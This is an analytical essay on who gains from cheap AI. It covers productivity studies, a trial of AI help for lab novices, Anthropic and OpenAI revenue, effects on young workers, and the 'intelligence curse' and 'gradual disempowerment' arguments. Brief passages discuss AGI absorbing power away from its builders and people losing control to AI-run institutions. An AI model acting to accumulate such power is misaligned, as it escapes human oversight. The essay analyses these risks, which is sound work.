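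People are poor judges of their own productivity. In a 2025 trial by Joel Becker and colleagues, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. More than 70 per cent of those who answered McKinsey's question about their own AI use were executives or senior managers, who may also have an interest in saying their investments work.

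AI can be useful to companies even if their earnings stay flat. If every firm in an industry uses AI to cut its costs by a tenth, competition may force them all to cut their prices, and customers get the benefit. A firm might need AI to stay in business even though its profits never rise.

### Novices in a laboratory

Physical work is a harder test for systems that can only give advice. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Together, the tasks resembled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to leading language models and the internet, and 76 to have only the internet. The models had no safety filters, so filters can't explain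 the result.

Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent). So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its results are compatible with AI more than doubling the chance of success or cutting it by three quarters.

Other measures looked better for AI. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis of the pooled tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

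The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for another task. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because many laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping. Newer models may give better advice, so the trial is a poor guide to what novices could do with the best systems of late 2026. But it shows that high scores on written biology tests do not guarantee success in the lab.

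### Who gains when thinking is for sale

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that companies and countries are racing to build advanced AI because each believes that "intelligence equals power" and that it would use that power best. Aguirre is most concerned with artificial general intelligence, which he defines as an autonomous, general system that matches or exceeds top human ability. He argues that such a system would absorb power instead of giving it to its builders.

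Aguirre proposes limiting the computing power available to AI. He thinks governments could enforce this because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. His proposal relies on legal authority and control of a scarce product, neither of which requires humans to out-think AI.

If two firms can rent the same AI model at the same price, the model gives neither an advantage. The firm with the better patents, the cheaper loans or the licence to operate keeps its lead. When thinking gets cheaper, much of the gain may go to whoever owns the other scarce things that people need to use it.

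Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, charges mostly by use and calls this a "pay-for-intelligence" model, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives its revenue as $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Computing and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion in that half-year, so about 55 per cent of what customers paid for machine thinking went on the chips, buildings and electricity that produced it. The figures come from a filing for a public share sale. American rules require an audit of the annual figures in such a filing but not the half-year ones, so the 2026 figures should count as unaudited.

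The same filing shows a loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge caused by the rise in the company's value. Its operating loss was $0.7 billion.

OpenAI's figures are less certain. Gupta, in *OpenAI's annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*, cites a newspaper report that its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, much the same as two months earlier. This estimate is unaudited, and such estimates usually multiply one month's sales by twelve. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* reports that earlier press estimates had been $70 billion. OpenAI released new models on 17 November without an immediate jump in revenue, but two weeks is too short to judge them, and a billing mistake had given many users a discount.

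Very few organisations can afford to supply AI on this scale. The Next Web's *McKinsey's new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional* projects from first-quarter results that the capital spending of the five largest data-centre companies will exceed $650 billion in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimates from the filing that Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing. The largest data centres under construction need about a gigawatt of electricity, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor, so their owners also depend on power companies and planning authorities.

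Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's founders will largely control the company indefinitely through a special class of shares. Company law gives them this power, as it does the Swedish families who control companies with a minority of the capital. Governments have legal power over the whole industry. The United States, for example, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022.

Persuasive AI could give the companies that build it another kind of influence. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign could use the best systems, those companies could decide which positions the systems will argue for.

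### What happens to workers

In Galor and Weil's economic model, machines raise the pay for thinking but not for strength. If machines start to do the thinking, mental work could end up like strength in the model. Its pay might not fall, but it would make up a shrinking share of the economy.

The early evidence from employment is mixed. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues used American payroll records to study the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service. Since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in these jobs had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed jobs, while older workers in the same jobs had done well. Technology companies also hired less after interest rates rose in 2022, which could explain part of the fall. But the gap remained when the researchers compared jobs within the same firm.

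In the same year, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI chatbots and found that the chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or working hours. Their data ended in 2024, before AI agents were common, and average pay and hours can stay level while firms hire fewer beginners. Both results may therefore be right, in which case AI is making some careers harder to enter before it much affects the people already in them.

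Managers have so far expected AI to cut jobs more often than it has. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 per cent thought AI would shrink their organisation's workforce over the following year. In 2026, only about half that share reported that it had. Even so, the share expecting cuts in the next year has risen to 39 per cent.

### The intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment

Companies' dependence on human work limits what they gain from AI, but it also protects workers. A company that needs people to check its software has to pay them, and they can threaten to leave. If AI learned to do the checking, the company's output could rise sharply, and the workers would lose that bargaining power.

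*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) applies this reasoning to whole societies by comparing a future economy run by AI with states that live on oil revenue. A government that depends on taxes has a reason to educate its citizens and keep them healthy, because productive people pay more tax. A government with large oil revenues can neglect them, and some such countries have stayed poor or badly governed despite their oil wealth. Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken the incentive for both governments and companies to invest in people in the same way.

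Political scientists disagree about how oil affects government. A 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the harm began only after the 1970s, when governments in many developing countries took the profits from foreign oil companies. If Andersen and Ross are right, the effect of a windfall depends heavily on who receives it, which supports Drago and Laine's concern about ownership. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and it remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can prevent the harm if they are in place first.

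*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society without any machine seizing power. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, that need disappears, along with much of the pressure to consider what people want. Losses in one area can also cause losses in another. For example, a company that no longer needs many workers could use its profits to lobby for lower taxes and weaker labour laws, and a government that gets most of its revenue from such companies has a reason to listen.

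If a few owners still give the orders, they will have gained power over everyone else. But if the owners have to follow their systems' advice to keep up with competitors, as in Hendrycks's example of the company that delegates more each year, perhaps no person will really be in charge. That would be a strange form of machine power, because the machines might never have sought it.

Pensioners are a partial counterexample to the idea that people lose power when their work is no longer needed. Most no longer work or fight, yet they have great political influence in many democracies because they vote and own property. Rich countries spend heavily on pensioners' health even though most will never return to work. People who lost their jobs to AI might keep their influence in the same way. But pensioners live among working people who expect to grow old, and no democracy has yet tested whether rights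 would survive if hardly anyone's work were needed.

*Why do we need social singularity? (2026)* points out that gradual accounts like this also assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The coding and laboratory results show that models can improve much faster than their effects grow. Such a lag would give people more time to respond, but would not remove the incentive to replace them.

### How cheap thinking could spread power

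Cheap AI could also help people who have little power now. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer could get help writing to a landlord, and a small charity could argue its case as fluently as a large one. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this possibility for charities and grassroots activists. In the three programming experiments, less experienced developers adopted AI more often and gained more from it, which narrowed the skill gap.

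AI can also make customers less dependent on their suppliers. In McKinsey's survey, 32 per cent of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with AI agents. Developers publish some capable models for anyone to download and run, which limits how much other companies can charge and what they can forbid.

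Large organisations, however, are adopting AI agents faster. Among those with revenue above $1 billion, the share using agents on a large scale rose from 27 to 40 per cent in a year, while among smaller ones it stayed at 22 per cent. Competing with an established company also takes more than the ability to make a product. More people can now publish an app, but a growing share of new apps attract hardly any users, while the largest companies already have their customers' attention.
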